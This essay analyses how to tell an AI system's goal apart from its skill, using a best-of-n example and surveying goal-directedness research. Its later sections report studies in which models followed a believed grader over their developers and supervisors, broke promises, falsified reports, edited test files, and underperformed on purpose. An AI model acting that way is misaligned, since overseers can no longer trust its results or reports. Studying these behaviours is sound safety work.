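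More varied training can settle which goal selection favors. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the coin experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for agents to collect coins anywhere. But an agent doesn't always adopt the goal that its training history favors. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner of a maze. Going to the corner was then no longer a perfect strategy, yet the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Under the selection version, the objective here is clearly the cheese, but that poorly predicts where the agents went.

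Selection can also favor a whole chain of effects. The frog's state helped it detect prey, and so eat and survive, and each step helps explain why the state exists today. Similarly, in a commercial best-of-n system, selecting for high scores usually produces good answers, which satisfy customers and bring in revenue, so the company keeps the system running. This history doesn't determine whether the system's purpose is to produce high scores, good answers or revenue.

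An experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows why the choice matters. Their agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned them nothing. They had apparently come to pursue keys for their own sake.

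### Budgets that nobody tested

Knowing what something is for often helps us predict what it will do. Someone who knows that a device is a smoke alarm can predict that it will sound when there is smoke, even if they know nothing about its circuits. Dennett calls this the design stance. In the three-answer example, the description "it is for giving good answers" predicts the output well at n = 40 but badly at n = 1,000, and we could not have predicted that change from the designers' intentions.

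The view is more useful for predicting what the designers will do next than what the system will do. The designers will probably lower n or correct the evaluator, and they will call either change a repair. Defenders of the view can reply that a function is what a thing is supposed to do, which needn't be what it will do. That is fair, but then the view doesn't help an operator who asks what the system is pursuing in order to know what to expect from it.

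Suppose the designers tested the system at up to 100 drafts, and a deployer (a company that runs it for its own users) sets n to 1,000. Millikan's discussion of normal conditions applies here. A desk lamp isn't defective just because it gives no light under water or at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit. Millikan concludes that normal conditions must be something like those in which a thing's ancestors succeeded. Defining them as the conditions in which the lamp works properly would be circular. They also can't be average conditions, because throwing every mouse but one into outer space wouldn't make outer space the normal place for the last mouse.

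By this standard, 1,000 drafts is an abnormal condition, and the system is more like a lamp under water than a broken lamp. Houkes and Vermaas could reach a similar conclusion, because the designers' plan for using the system never covered so many drafts and the designers' tests gave no reason to think the system would work with that many. So under both versions, quality can still be the objective, and the failure can be attributed to the deployer's setting.

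But the deployer may have had a purpose too. A security tester might set n to 1,000 to find the evaluator's mistakes, and would be pleased that 63% of the returned answers are overrated. Beth Preston distinguishes a thing's proper function from the role it plays in a particular system. Plates are for serving food, but they also work well as saucers under potted plants. In Preston's terms, the tester's device is for answering questions, but it also works well as a detector of bad scores. On Neander's theory of artifacts, the tester's intention is enough to give the system that function. The same run then counts as a failure for one user and a success for another.

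The design-intent view is most useful for assigning responsibility. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, explain that the law doesn't treat AI systems as persons, so people must bear liability. They worry that nobody will, because developers may lack the state of mind the law requires and users may be too far removed from the decisions. Asking what the designers intended and tested helps separate these cases. For example, a developer who clearly warned against using more than 100 drafts is in a different position from one who advertised that more drafts always help.

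Chiappetta and Mahari themselves focus on behaviour. They propose rating a system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities, including purpose and foresight. The average rating would determine how much human oversight the system needs. They haven't yet validated this test. One of their suggested safeguards is to limit how far ahead a system plans, to reduce its foresight. A larger search budget could therefore raise a system's rating, and so the amount of oversight it needs, even if its designers' intentions stayed the same. On the design-intent view, its objective would then also be the same.

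### Designers who disagree

Most systems have many designers, who may all say they want quality but mean different things by it. Suppose three colleagues agree on the value of ordinary and good answers in the three-answer example but disagree about overrated ones. A safety engineer thinks a convincing false proof does serious harm and values it at −10. A researcher thinks it is merely worthless. A sales manager values it as highly as a good answer, because customers can't tell the difference.

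| Designer | Value of an overrated answer | Best number of drafts | Average value at 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer | −10 | 21 | −5.6 |
| Researcher | 0 | 38 | 0.7 |
| Sales manager | 2 | no limit | 2.0 |

At 1,000 drafts, the system fails disastrously by the safety engineer's standard but works almost perfectly by the sales manager's. If its objective is whatever its designers intended, it seems to have three objectives or none. On the selection version, we can avoid this problem by looking at whose opinion actually determined the training data and the number of drafts, though different people may have decided each.

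On the intention version, the objective could instead be whatever the company's official specification states. That would give a single answer, at least where the specification is clear. But the company could then change the system's objective by rewriting that document, without changing any weight, score or setting.

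## Whether behaviour at several budgets can separate goals from skill

On the behavioural account, a system has whatever goal best explains and predicts what it does. A company therefore can't change what its system pursues by rewriting the specification, because the system's answers stay the same. A larger search budget does change the answers, so anyone who holds this account has to say whether the goal has changed or only the system's skill in pursuing it.

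### Predicting a chess program

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett introduced the method behind this account by asking how someone might predict a chess computer's next move. They could work through the physics of the machine (the physical stance) or through its program (the design stance). But the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent does better with the intentional stance, which means supposing that the computer has certain goals and information, and expecting the most rational move given both.

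Dennett holds that something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategy someone uses to predict it, and that the same person can switch stances at will. An engineer who knows a best-of-n system's selection rule, its n and how often the policy writes each kind of answer can predict the output from the design stance, with little need to mention a goal. Attributing a goal is more useful to a user who sees only the answers.

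Dennett also says that when such a prediction fails, people first look for something the system didn't know or a goal they had weighted wrongly, and only later question its rationality. If the three-answer system returns a flawed proof, it may have been pursuing a sound proof and missed the error, or it may have been pursuing a high score. Both explanations treat the system as rational, and Dennett's method gives no basis for choosing between them.

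Another of Dennett's examples shows that the method requires little of a machine's internals. Cummins (1986) quotes and disputes it in *Inexplicit Information*. The designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board, even though nothing in the program expressed the aim of getting the queen out early.

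Cummins agrees that the description is useful but denies that the program thinks it should bring its queen out early, and suggests other ways the habit could arise. The program might consider its least valuable pieces first and try the others only if it finds no acceptable move. If its evaluation function favors aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, it will soon reach the queen. Or strong opponents might exploit the program's weak tactics until only a queen move can protect its knights, in which case, Cummins remarks, bringing the queen out is the opponent's goal.

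These explanations predict the same play against strong opponents but different play against weak ones. A search deep enough to reach the chase might also end the habit. The designer's description could therefore be accurate at one budget, against one kind of opponent, and wrong elsewhere. "It seeks good answers" is a similarly limited description of the three-answer system.

### A number for goal-directedness

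MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula. On their definition, a system is directed at a utility function U to the extent that we can predict its choices by supposing that it optimizes U. To allow for imperfect skill, they use a family of predictions. For a single choice among k options, the predicted probability of option d is

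p_β(d) = exp(β × U(d)) / (the sum of exp(β × U) over all k options)

At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the system picks the best option more reliably. Their measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses the β that predicts best and compares it with a random guess:

MEG = (average log-probability of the actual choices under p_β) − log(1/k)

In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. With the best-fitting β, the model also predicts 80%, and its average log-probability is −0.50. Predicting by coin flip gives −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69. The formula describes the goal with U and the skill with β. A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80% of the time also gets 0.19, with a negative β, because its choices are just as unlikely to be chance.

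We can apply the formula to the three-answer system by treating the kind of answer it returns as a choice among three options. The highest possible value is then 1.10.

| Draws (n) | Directedness at true value | Directedness at score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.76 (avoiding it) |
| 40 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 (avoiding it) | 0.33 |

Taken literally, these results mean that the system avoids high scores at n = 1, seeks quality at n = 40 and seeks high scores at n = 1,000. The zero at n = 40 is especially strange, because the system chose every answer there by its score. The formula assumes that the three kinds of answer are equally available, which implies that anything that seeks high scores will return mostly overrated answers. It doesn't account for how rarely the policy writes them. If we also record which drafts were available each time, the hypothesis that the system seeks high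 scores correctly predicts every choice at every budget.

MacDermott and colleagues warn that the measure depends heavily on the choice of variables, and two almost identical policies can get very different values if they end up in different situations. They suggest that changing a system's situation might distinguish its true goal from one that is merely correlated with it. Changing the budget seems a natural way to try this.

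### Any reward fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give a reason to doubt that behaviour at several budgets will be enough to separate goals from skill. They asked whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies to any agent that might make mistakes.

Let a reward function R assign a number to every action in every situation. A planner p is whatever turns a reward into behaviour, including all its skill, biases and blunders. If π is the agent's complete behaviour, a planner and a reward explain it when

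p(R) = π

The observer sees the agent's policy π and wants to infer its reward R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner p maps that reward to that policy, so that p(R) = π. For example, a planner that produces π whatever reward it receives satisfies this equation for every R. More observations can't help, because the result holds even when the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation.

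Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation would not remove the ambiguity, even if it excluded such planners as contrived. They give three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward, all of them very simple. Suppose the three-answer system has one good draft and one overrated draft, and returns the overrated one. The table shows the three pairs for this choice, followed by the explanation the system's designers would probably give.

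| Planner | Reward for the good answer | Reward for the overrated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the overrated answer whatever the reward | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the answer with the highest reward | 0 | 1 |
| Picks the answer with the lowest reward | 0 | −1 |
| Tries for the highest reward but misjudges overrated answers | 1 | 0 |

All four pairs lead to the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running a pair's planner on its reward generates the behaviour the pair explains, so the pair can't be much simpler than that behaviour. A few short instructions turn a description of the behaviour into any of the degenerate pairs. For the second pair, the instruction is to reward whatever the agent does. The degenerate pairs are therefore hardly more complex than the behaviour, and no other explanation can be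 much simpler than they are.

The designers' explanation probably needs more information, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. This can get complicated with people. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An explanation that treats this effect as a bias has to state how large it was and why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer only a qualitative argument that the designers' explanation needs more information, and they call this claim a conjecture. Which explanation is shorter also depends on the programming language used to write them, since a sufficiently odd language could make any explanation short.

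Choosing the simplest explanation of a system's behaviour doesn't even tell us whether it pursues a reward or the negative of that reward. For any planner p, we can define a reversed planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative. If we reverse both the planner and the reward, the behaviour stays the same and the description is about as long as before. We therefore can't distinguish a system that wants good answers and sometimes misjudges them from one that wants bad answers and plans backwards this way.

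Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as a reasonable attempt to reach them. People often agree about each other's aims and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

### What more budgets add

Observing a system at several budgets does not solve the problem, because the theorem covers behaviour in any number of situations and the budget can be part of the situation. A record of the system at 1, 40 and 1,000 draws is just a longer description of behaviour, so the same proof applies. We therefore cannot assume that the budget affects skill but not the goal, vary it, and call whatever stays constant the goal.

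If the reward can change with the budget, we could explain the system's behaviour by a reward for quality at n = 40 and for high scores at n = 1,000, or by a different reward at every budget. Behaviour at one budget would then give us no information about the reward at another. We can learn from comparing budgets only if we assume that the reward stays fixed.

Behaviour at several budgets can't separate goals from skill unless we also assume something about how the system uses its budget. If any planner is allowed, one that ignores its reward fits every record. Suppose the system draws n drafts, compares them correctly by its reward and returns the best one. If the reward were quality, it would return a good answer whenever it had drawn one, which would happen 98.5% of the time at n = 40 and almost always at n = 1,000. The actual figures are 94.7% and 36.8%. The difference at n = 40 would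 be easy to overlook, but under this assumption the difference at n = 1,000 rules out quality as the reward. A fixed preference for high scores fits both figures.

With these assumptions, observing the system at several budgets can reveal its goal. But whether the goal changes with the budget is one of the disputed questions, and assuming a fixed reward presupposes that it doesn't. The result depends just as much on assuming that the system compares answers correctly. If the system can misjudge overrated answers in the same way every time, a fixed preference for quality again fits the record perfectly.

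### Inferring goals and budgets together

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) shows how much an observer can learn by accepting assumptions of this kind. In its example, an agent in a maze can go to a blue star or an orange star. It goes to the orange star when both are easy to reach, but to the blue one when the route to the orange star is harder to find, though not longer. No fixed reward explains both choices if the agent always plans perfectly, but a preference for orange explains them if the agent can look only a few steps ahead.

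The usual way to model imperfect agents is to add noise, so that they choose better options more often but not always, as in the MEG formula. A noise model can't explain the choice between the stars, because its predictions depend only on how good each option is, not on how hard it is to find. Jacob and colleagues instead treat the agent's search budget as unknown and estimate it together with the rewards. This is practical for search methods that improve their answer step by step, since running the search once to the largest budget also gives the result for every smaller one.

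The researchers tested the method on five simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. The agents' budgets let them look 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. They estimated the value of the positions they could reach and tended to move toward the best. From the agents' routes alone, the researchers estimated the rewards and budgets, then predicted the agents' moves in positions left out of the estimation.

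| Model of the agents | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No lookahead | 5% |
| Always looks 20 steps ahead | 16% |
| Noise | 20% |
| Unknown search budget | 44% |

The method recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, while the noise model showed no significant differences among the agents. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining prediction errors entirely to mistakes in the estimated rewards. In this experiment, then, the method measured skill much better than it identified goals.

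The method also relied on correct assumptions about the agents. Jacob and colleagues gave all five agents the same fixed rewards, and the method assumed that the rewards were the same. It also used the agents' own formula for valuing positions. If the agent that looked 20 steps ahead and the agent that looked one step ahead had wanted different exits, the method would have either attributed the difference in their behaviour to their budgets or failed to explain it. The researchers describe the test as a demonstration under ideal conditions. They also applied the method to human chess games, where it's usually safe to assume that both players want to win, and the estimated budgets correlated with the players' skill.

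The three-answer system shows how an estimated budget can test a goal. Suppose an observer knows how often the policy writes each kind of answer but not n, the number of drafts, and finds that 1.4% of returned answers are ordinary and 3.9% are overrated. If the system seeks high scores, it returns an ordinary answer with probability 0.899^n and an overrated one with probability 1 − 0.999^n, and both percentages give an n of about 40. If the system seeks quality and compares drafts correctly, the share of ordinary answers still gives an n of about 40. But the system would then return an overrated answer only if every draft were overrated, so 3.9% would imply less than half a draft. The two estimates agree only if the system seeks high scores, so even a single budget can be informative when the observer knows how the system searches. As before, the test doesn't rule out a system that seeks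 quality but consistently misjudges overrated answers.

### Performance compared with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate goals from skill differently, by measuring a model's abilities on their own and then checking whether it uses them. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

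A value of 1 means that the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does badly by anyone else's standards.

In one task, a model had to pick two of three to five blocks and stack them into the tallest possible tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of a block, then used its errors to simulate how tall a tower it could have built by measuring just as carefully. Most models built shorter towers than the simulated ones, and all of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but carried on after measuring each block once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to reach the simulated height.

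These models are now old, so the results matter less than the method. Models that scored well on one task generally scored well on the others, which suggests that the measure reflects the model as well as the task. But it covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another aim from its training, such as finishing quickly, which the measure doesn't identify. Everitt and colleagues also assume that a short subtask takes less motivation than a long task, since otherwise a lack of effort on the subtask would look like a lack of ability.

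The goal-directedness of a best-of-n system depends on whether we count the evaluator's mistakes as a lack of ability. Two engineers could disagree about this while applying the same formula to the same behaviour, with true value as the measure of performance and a random draft as the baseline. One tests the evaluator on random pairs of drafts, finds that it ranks about 499 in 500 correctly, and might conclude that the system can nearly always find its best draft. By that standard, the system's goal-directedness is 0.91 at n = 40 and −0.40 at n = 1,000, as if it had begun to work against the goal. The other engineer might say that the system is unable to recognize an overrated answer. It is then doing as well as it can at both budgets, so its goal-directedness is 1.

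### Predicting a perfectly rational agent

An agent's behaviour can be hard to predict even when it makes no mistakes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent is perfectly rational and knows exactly how its decisions turn out in the environment where we observe it. Even then, we often can't infer much about its decisions in a new environment, because we don't know what it believes about causes.

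Bellot and colleagues give the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to keep as many patients healthy as possible. The outcome is related to blood pressure. Suppose the system must now treat people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs the system might have, both consistent with everything it has observed so far. Under the first, A would work for 20% of these patients and B for 80%, while under the second, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. The same goal and the same past behaviour are therefore compatible with opposite choices.

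Observing the system in more environments narrows the range of beliefs it could have, and sometimes lets us rule out a decision. But if we know only that part of the environment has changed, and not how, we can't rule out anything.

These results assume that we know what the agent is trying to maximize. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has learned to pursue a substitute, such as its own idea of a patient's health. If we don't know how the substitute relates to the real measure, we can't infer anything from the agent's behaviour about its choices in a new environment. We can infer something if we assume that the two are closely related. In the medical example, they assume that when the real measure indicates health, there is at least a 90% probability that the substitute does too. This limits how strongly the system could prefer either treatment, but not enough to rule one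 out.

Someone who has measured how well a best-of-n system does its intended task at many search budgets still needs to know how the evaluator's score relates to task quality before they can predict how well the system will do at a larger budget. Predicting behaviour in a new environment poses a similar problem, though a larger budget isn't quite the same as a new environment.

### Whether there is a fact to find

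Rajcic and Søgaard report a failed attempt to read goals from networks' weights, and they think the search for an objective measure of goal-directedness is mistaken. Several of their arguments vary the example of the mouse and its cheese. If there is no cheese in the maze, walking at random is as good a way to get it as any other, so behaviour can't show whether the mouse wants it. If the cheese is a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every path is equally good. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system has no goal-directedness toward anything it can't affect, which may cover these cases. But Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this result depends on how we set up the model, particularly on what we count as affecting the outcome.

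The same difficulty in telling a goal from a slightly more specific one arises here. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter could settle many such questions by moving or replacing the cheese. But each answer leaves room for a more specific question, so a finite number of experiments will never single out one exact description.

Adding a second mouse makes it harder to separate goals from skill. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The observer now has goals too, and the mouse it is watching may be reasoning about the observer. The available methods for modelling such situations quickly require too much computation.

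Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of it. If Dennett is right, they argue, several interpretations can be equally valid as long as each predicts successfully in its own context. They accept that such measures may be useful in practice. For safety, they would rather watch how systems act in realistic simulations than try to work out the systems' goals.

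Even if much of this is right, some descriptions are better than others. A description that predicts accurately at budgets we haven't tried, as well as at the one where we fitted it, is better than one that is accurate only where we fitted it. Suppose an observer sees the three-answer system only at n = 40, where 3.9% of the returned answers are overrated, and considers three descriptions. The table shows the share of returned answers that each predicts will be overrated at other budgets.

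| Description | At 10 draws | At 40 draws | At 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks quality, with random slips | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Seeks the highest score | 1.0% | 3.9% | 63.2% |
| Seeks quality, but always rates overrated answers highest | 1.0% | 3.9% | 63.2% |
| What the system does | 1.0% | 3.9% | 63.2% |

The observer can calculate the second row from the data at n = 40. If 3.9% of returned answers are overrated and the system returns an overrated answer whenever it draws one, each draft must have a 0.1% chance of being overrated. The observer can then predict that 63.2% of returned answers will be overrated at n = 1,000, a prediction that could easily have been wrong. The description with random slips fits equally well at n = 40 but is badly wrong at n = 1,000, whatever anyone's point of view.

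This also limits what follows from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which assumes that the observer already knows the agent's complete behaviour and so has nothing left to predict. In practice, we know what a system does at a few budgets and want to know what it will do at others. The explanation "it seeks the highest score" gives us a prediction for a new budget, but a reward that gives 1 to whatever the system has done so far does not. Dennett's test therefore rules out some explanations that the theorem allows.

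Behaviour at several budgets doesn't rule out every description of the system's goal. "It seeks the highest score" and "it seeks quality but always rates overrated answers highest" predict the same behaviour at every budget. So does the reversed description, on which the system wants low scores but plans in a way that produces high ones. Most people would reject the reversed description because they assume that a system which reliably gets something probably wants it. The same assumption gives some support to the first description over the second, but the system's designers have a reason to prefer the second, since it describes the fault they want to fix.

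On a strict version of the behavioural account, these two descriptions are equally correct because they make the same predictions. Someone who thinks there is more to having a goal will want evidence that running the system at more budgets can't provide. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that understanding a network's internal workings might reveal goals in a way that holds up better in new conditions. Arghal and colleagues go further, concluding from their grid experiments that researchers have to examine what a model represents internally as well as run behavioural tests.

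## What changing the parts and looking inside them shows

Besides running a system at more budgets, engineers can replace one part and keep the others, or examine what a network computes before it answers.

### Swapping parts

The table shows the average true value of the answers the three-answer system returns, first unchanged and then after each of four changes.

| Change | 1 draw | 40 draws | 1,000 draws |
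|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.91 | 0.74 |
| Evaluator scores overrated answers at 0 | 1.10 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Policy never writes overrated answers | 1.10 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Evaluator scores ordinary answers highest | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Search returns a random draft | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

At n = 1,000, correcting the evaluator raises the true value by 1.26, and so does removing overrated answers from the policy. Doing both raises it no further. The failure therefore occurs only when the policy sometimes writes such answers and the evaluator scores them too high, and we can't divide the lost value between the two. The gain from correcting the evaluator isn't a reason to blame the evaluator alone, because changing the policy produces the same gain.

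The two parts differ more in how they steer the system. At n = 1,000, engineers can make the system return ordinary answers or good answers almost every time by moving that kind to the top of the evaluator's ranking. Large changes to the policy may not do this. If the policy wrote good answers 90% of the time instead of 10%, with as many overrated ones as before, the system would still return an overrated answer 63% of the time. At this budget, the output depends on how often the policy writes the top-ranked kind. Halving the rate of overrated answers, to one draft in 2,000, lowers their share of the output to 39%.

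The evaluator can still steer the system only toward answers that the policy supplies. If engineers rank a new kind of answer highest but the policy almost never writes it, the system usually gives the kind ranked next.

These swaps support the view that the evaluator directs a large search, but they don't settle whether correcting the evaluator repairs the system or changes its objective.

### Changing a policy's beliefs about its grader

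Swapping parts is easy in best-of-n because the policy and the evaluator are separate programs. But a policy may learn during training what its grader rewards, and engineers can't remove that knowledge by replacing the grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such knowledge affects what a model does. The study, by OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model used in training, a program that marks a test, or a monitor that watches the model in use. This definition is stricter than Turner's test for a reward optimizer, which an agent can pass without representing reward at all.

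A prompt alone occasionally exposes reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes asking a model for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But prompts are unreliable because models often suspect a trick. GPT-5.5, for example, took a stated conflict between a grader and users as a test and wrote its code in the users' style. A model's written reasoning is also unreliable, since a model can act on a belief without mentioning it.

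The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them further on thousands of documents they had generated, such as news articles, textbooks and internal memos. The documents described a fictional world in which the grader prefers a certain style of code, but never showed an AI model complying, so that a model couldn't copy the behaviour.

Their first attempts didn't work. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law that favored list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python). The model concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions. A model that cared only about its users could similarly adopt a grader's preference by assuming that users shared it.

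To rule this out, the researchers set two parties against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (how often the first copy uses comprehensions) − (how often the second copy does)

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, one that follows users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap near zero. Each copy was trained on 9,200 documents, half about each party. Other versions of the experiment used two other style choices, quotation marks and error handling, and replaced users with OpenAI's leadership or the EU law.

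### What the measurements found

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, versions of a model saved at successive stages of training. All four came from one training run of o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies to cover every combination of style and parties.

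The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps among users, leadership and EU law changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences. The growth was clear on short Python exercises but uncertain on longer ones from a standard programming benchmark.

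The researchers also tested honesty, because the choice of quotation marks harms nobody. They taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and taught another the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain tool, even though it needed that tool to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
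|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint apparently kept its promises because it predicted that the grader would reward this. It did so against the wishes of its supposed developers, since its documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. Someone who saw only the 9% would probably call it honest. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, also had a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late one.

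The researchers then studied two open models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained them on coding tasks that rewarded passing the tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. The average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training had probably taught the models something more general than editing tests.

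### How far to trust the method

To check the method against known cases, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader.

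The researchers blame that model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, and the training to please users had worked less well than the other two kinds of training. When asked whom it served, the model named users 82% of the time, while the version trained to please the grader named the grader 99% of the time. The measured gaps also moved toward users compared with the original model. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the check, which relied on training the models so that the correct answers would be known. The method seems better at detecting a change in a model than at establishing which party the model favors overall.

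The trend across o3's training is a change of this kind, but it could have other causes, such as later checkpoints recalling the documents more often. On ten of the tests, among the longest fifth of the reasoning texts, the share that mentioned the implanted preferences rose from about 1% to 11%. When the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew. But at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of the ten tests met this condition, so the comparison rests on a small and possibly unusual sample.

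Training on documents can also have unintended effects. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, describes an attempt to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would make it unlearn its abilities if it scored too well on a benchmark. The model sometimes concluded that the unlearning had already happened, and did badly on purpose because it thought it wasn't smart enough to do well. The team never broadly compared the models before and after the document training, so they can't rule out subtler side effects.

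Even a perfect measurement of the gap would leave part of a model's goal unknown. One model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, and another might want to avoid retraining so that it can pursue something else later. Both would do what they thought the grader rewarded. The follow-up says the results fit either description, but considers the first more likely for current models. To distinguish the two, it suggests changing models' beliefs about whether graders have any power over their long-term aims, which should matter only to the second kind of model.

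### A policy that contains a picture of its evaluator

The o3 results fit Paul Christiano's prediction that training would eventually favor policies that choose whatever they expect to earn reward. The results come from a single training run, and the early checkpoint was much less sensitive to its grader, so they don't refute the weaker claim that training on reward needn't produce a policy that seeks reward. But we can no longer safely assume that a policy's aims are independent of its evaluator.

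This makes it harder to say whether the system pursues the policy's objective or the evaluator's. Changing the evaluator in the three-answer system doesn't affect any individual draft, but changing a reward-seeking policy's beliefs about the evaluator does, even without selection.

Suppose the policy in the three-answer example learns to write overrated answers half the time, because they get the top score, and good answers the other half. Four drafts then give a 94% chance of returning an overrated answer, while the original policy would need about 2,770 drafts for the same chance. Correcting the evaluator also works less well than it would with the original policy. With four drafts, it lowers the share of overrated answers returned to 6%, but with one draft the share stays at 50% until the policy learns from the corrected scores.

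A reward-seeking policy follows its beliefs about the evaluator, which may be wrong. The copies in the study held opposite beliefs, both invented by the researchers. Proponents of the policy view can fairly call such an objective the policy's, since it is located in the policy and remains after the actual evaluator is removed. But any description of the objective has to mention an evaluator.

The experiment also resembles the rat-and-water test that Abel and Ho cite, with the grader's preference in place of the water. By that test, "do what the grader rewards" is a better candidate for the late checkpoint's goal than "write comprehensions".

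A policy can also learn about its evaluator's flaws. Anthropic describes how to build such a model for research. The first step is to train an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, on synthetic documents about 52 biases of reward models. Anthropic says that the finished model had internalized a misaligned objective, and that testers who could only question it from outside struggled to expose this.

Højmark and colleagues summarize Anthropic's findings on the internals of Claude Fable 5, which represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit for reward. The difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being graded, it earned less reward and its behaviour changed, mostly in style and presentation. This is therefore good evidence that the representation guides some choices, but weaker evidence that it contains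 the model's main goal.

### What probes found in a grid world

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about that fact.

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI, as it navigated grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model saw the whole grid as text, with a letter marking the goal, and chose one move at a time. They used probes on activations recorded just before the model began to reason to classify each square as a wall, open space, the goal or the agent (the model's own position).

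The probe labelled roughly 70% to 75% of squares correctly. It located the goal and the agent only approximately, and often labelled several neighboring squares as the goal. Even on the largest grids, though, its best guess was on average less than two steps from the true position. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, labelled 39% of squares correctly. The network therefore seems to hold a rough map in a form that takes some computation to read.

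After the model had reasoned, the probes' accuracy on the map fell from 75% to 60%, while their accuracy in predicting its next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, where guessing would give 25%. For sequences of five or more moves, the probes did better before the reasoning than after it, though they were rarely right. Before reasoning, they predicted all of the first five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the network from describing its surroundings toward choosing its next step.

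A powerful probe might compute the route itself instead of decoding the model's plan. If so, larger probes should do better, but a four-layer probe did no better overall than a two-layer one.

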